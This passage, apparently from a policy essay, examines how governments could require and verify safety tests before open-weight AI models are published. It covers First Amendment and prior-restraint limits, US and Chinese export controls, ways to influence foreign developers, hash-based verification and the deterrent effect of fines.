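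Nobody knows these percentages, so regulators would have to estimate them, and developers would have a reason to dispute any estimate that led to an expensive test. The proportionality test also supports exempting harmless models more than it supports exempting small companies. A $300,000 test is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Meta, but if their models are equally dangerous, the public gains just as much from testing either one. In that case, a subsidy would protect the start-up while keeping the test.

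## Can release-time rules reach publication and foreign developers?

A good test reduces risk only if a government can require it. American free-speech law may limit officials' power to delay publication, and no country's law binds every developer whose weights people can download. Governments can still influence many releases before they happen, including some foreign ones, but neither a court order nor an export ban can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

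### When a test becomes a licence to publish

A law that requires tests before publication can leave the final decision to the developer or give it to an official. If the law requires only testing and disclosure, the developer may publish the weights once it has reported the results, even if they are alarming. If an official can forbid release, the developer has to wait for permission, and in effect needs a licence to publish. A waiting period is a middle option. If developers had to file their results 30 days before release, officials could not block publication themselves, but they could warn software companies or ask a court to intervene.

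Disclosure alone does more for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because an unfavorable report can push a company to fix a model it hosts. When such a report comes out alongside the weights, it mainly helps attackers choose which model to download. To be useful, the report has to reach someone with the power to act on it before the weights are released.

A power to forbid release is more effective but easier to challenge in American courts, which are more suspicious of rules that block publication than of penalties that follow it. Disclosure duties also carry some legal risk, because they compel a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Test scores are more factual than those reports, so a duty to disclose them should be easier to defend.

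### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers software or model weights. The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department used export rules to deny him permission to share either the program's source code or a paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech.

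*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that this reasoning protects the code engineers write to train a model but probably not the weights. People read and discuss training code, while weights are instructions to a machine, more like the compiled "object code" that the appeals court in Bernstein's case did not protect. That ruling isn't binding on later courts, because the case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it.

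Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about California's SB 1047, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a model's weights rarely express anyone's message, because no person writes them or can read them. The bill restricted weights because of what they could do, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind even on source code, which is much more expressive.

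Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and designs guardrails. On this view, a rule requiring a developer to filter virology out of its training data could interfere with speech even if the weights themselves were not speech.

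*The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and states that courts have consistently treated code as expressive and that limits on publishing it face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. This overstates the precedents, since Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts accepted limits on software because of its function, such as programs that get around copy protection and files for making untraceable guns.

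If a court decided that weights deserve some protection, the level of scrutiny would depend largely on how the law described the danger. A rule that applies regardless of what a model's outputs express would probably face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important interest and a reasonably well-fitted rule. A rule aimed at particular subjects would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

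Courts could therefore treat hacking tests and biology tests differently. A hacking test can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, which is conduct. A biology test usually measures what the model writes about pathogens, so a court could see a rule based on it as a rule about content. Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less sure that courts would accept loss of control over AI as a justification, because it may seem too abstract.

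### Prior restraint and its safeguards

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks expression before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take the case to mean that publication must threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before the government can block it.

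The government met that standard once, in 1979, when a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order against one AI developer would likewise become pointless if a rival published an equivalent model.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme for models more leniently, as an administrative prior restraint. If the scheme affects protected speech, it would generally need four safeguards:

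- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

In the October Lawfare article *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, since a law with those protections would have a better chance of surviving whichever way the courts decide. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, without regard to content, may not need them.

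Some of the safeguards do not fit open-weight models well. A published threshold would meet the requirement for clear standards better than the kind of overall judgement that OpenAI made about gpt-oss and that the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends. Placing the burden of proof on the agency is harder to reconcile with safety practice, in which the developer usually has to show that a model is safe. A law could require the developer to supply the test results and the agency to explain why those results justify a refusal.

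Deadlines cause the most trouble. If the law allows publication when an agency runs out of time, nobody can undo the release, but a court may strike down a law that lets the agency wait indefinitely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials to approve a film quickly or go to court to stop it. A similar rule for weights could give an agency 30 days to test a model, then require it to persuade a judge that it needed longer.

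Whether the scheme is constitutional can depend on how officials run it as well as how legislators write it. In October 2026 the Tenth Circuit's *Cozy Inn v. City of Salina* upheld a ruling that Salina, Kansas, had imposed a prior restraint through its handling of a business's application for a sign permit. An AI agency that left applications unanswered would invite the same kind of claim. According to the 2024 Lawfare article, an agency could also fail by rejecting developers' safety certificates without reading them, or by setting a standard impossibly high so that nobody could meet it. But the article does not treat a rule as unconstitutional merely because current safeguards are too weak to pass. It compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

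A federal agency would also need authority from Congress. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so Congress may have to let the agency update its tests without repeating the full rulemaking process.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. US controls generally do not cover technology or software already available to the public without restriction. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the agency's reason, that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". BIS moved to rescind the whole rule that May.

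The word "currently" allowed for a different judgement about a more dangerous model. But a rule requiring an export licence to post weights online would closely resemble the one Bernstein challenged, so it would revive the dispute over speech.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work at the right chokepoints. These include unpublished weights, because the developer still has the only copies, and advanced chips, because a foreign developer needs them to train its next model. Access to a hosted model can be another. Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown affected every customer because the company could not check each user's nationality in real time. But an order to an exporter cannot retrieve published weights from people the exporter has never dealt with.

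The US government has so far used these tools mainly against conduct around open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the government's complaints concerned fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, not open weights. Acting on those complaints might slow a foreign developer, but it would not test the developer's model or make its release safer.

### China's October 2026 draft

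On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, overseas customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but the rules would cover downloading or otherwise transferring a controlled model, or running it on servers abroad.

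China's draft export rules would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The exemption reflects the fact that controls can't recall a published file. GLM-5.3 was already available for download, so the draft could affect its successors but not the copies people already have.

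An exemption like this could encourage developers to publish before the final list takes effect. China has partly closed that gap by requiring advance registration for some transfers since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

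China therefore has a checkpoint before publication, which American critics of domestic rules often assume it lacks. The draft would prohibit exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that discover vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But the checkpoint is not necessarily a safety check, because officials could register a model without asking what it can do after retraining, and a government that wants to keep technology from rivals may approve a model that is dangerous to everyone.

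### If the best open models are foreign

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, as Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A strict American rule does not stop an attacker from downloading one of them. It could make matters worse if it held back a well-tested American model and users chose a poorly tested foreign one.

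The objection is weaker when an American developer would be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, because the rule then keeps that ability from attackers until a rival catches up. It is also weaker against a required test than against a ban. Hedlin argues that abandoning open weights would leave the worldwide market to Chinese models, but American models that passed the test could still compete there.

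Governments have several ways to influence foreign developers as well.

| Lever | When it acts | Whom it influences | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Before release, if a developer fears losing sales; a ban on a published model acts afterwards | Developers with paying customers in the country | Developers with no business there, and people who download privately |
| Download platforms | At upload, or later by removal | Most ordinary users | People who use another platform or share files directly |
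| Public procurement | Before release, through the prospect of a contract | Developers that want government customers | Developers that don't |
| Agreement between states | Before release, if each state enforces the same tests | Developers in the participating countries | Developers elsewhere |

#### Market access

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. If the model poses systemic risk, a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. That gives officials someone to contact before release. The requirement matters most to a company such as Z.AI, which sells subscriptions, and least to a group that releases its weights for free and earns nothing in Europe.

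If the United States banned a foreign model after its publication, users might bring a free-speech claim, because the right to receive information extends to material from abroad. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access even to foreign propaganda.

#### Download platforms

A law could require platforms to refuse any highly capable model uploaded without evidence of testing. This check would happen before the weights spread if the model was first released on an American platform such as Hugging Face. But a Chinese developer could instead upload the model to Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, where anyone could copy it.

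#### Public procurement

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and Hedlin thinks the payments would need to total tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also wants the agencies that benefit most from running their own models to favour secure American ones.

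Procurement acts early, while a developer can still filter its training data, and it avoids most of the prior-restraint problem because a developer that turns down the money can still publish. It can also draw users away from a less safe foreign model by offering a better one. But an attacker would choose the less safe model, so procurement does more to protect ordinary users from faults than to prevent deliberate misuse.

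#### Agreements between states

Only an agreement between the two countries could subject Chinese and American developers to the same tests before release. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would then give up something comparable. The United States could also share methods for building safer models, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents. Neither commits developers to any testing.

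Each government could check the other's published models by downloading and retraining them, but it would discover a broken promise only after the weights had spread. Checking earlier would require each government to show unreleased weights to its rival's inspectors, which both would probably resist.

### Verifying tests before release

Mark and Scher describe three American agencies whose methods a regulator could borrow. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of development, so it sees problems before the final application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately.

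Copies of open weights are much easier to check than copies of an aircraft, because every true copy of the weights is identical. The developer could give the regulator the finished file, and both could compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. The regulator would test the file and publish the hash on release day. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then confirm that they matched the tested version. Compressed versions have different hashes, so the developer would have to submit each one it planned to publish.

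The hash proves which model the regulator examined, but not that the developer reported its test results honestly. To check the results, the regulator could rerun a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer falsified 10 of its 100 reported results. If the regulator repeats 20 tests chosen at random, and a repeat always exposes a false result, it has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. In practice, scores vary between runs, so the regulator would need to set in advance how large a difference counts as suspicious.

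Sampling can't reveal an attack that the developer never tried, so the regulator would also have to retrain the model. If a small official team got much more dangerous help from the model than the developer reported, the developer's attack was probably too weak. The regulator would need secure computers for this, since a leak during the review would make the model public before anyone had approved it.

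A regulator could accept a foreign agency's tests instead of repeating them, much as aviation authorities often rely on each other's certificates. The regulator would need to trust the agency's independence and know that the agency had retrained the model.

### Penalties after release

Penalties can change a developer's decision before release if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds the gain. Suppose a company with €2 billion in yearly turnover would earn an extra €40 million by skipping a retraining test and publishing early. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €60 million. If the company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of paying that fine, the expected cost is €30 million, and skipping the test looks profitable. At 80 percent, the expected cost is €48 million, which is more than the company would gain. Better verification can therefore deter as effectively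 as a larger fine, because it makes the fine more likely.

Fines deter less when a developer can't pay them or has no assets within the regulator's reach. Fines for skipping a required test work better than fines for the eventual harm. A regulator can establish that a company never retrained its model as part of the test, but investigators may never learn which downloaded model a criminal used.

Even if the company pays a fine in full, every copy of the published weights still works. A regulator can also order a company to repair or withdraw a hosted model. Once the weights are published, the regulator could spend the fine on outside defences or require an inspection before the company's next release, but neither would change the copies people already have.
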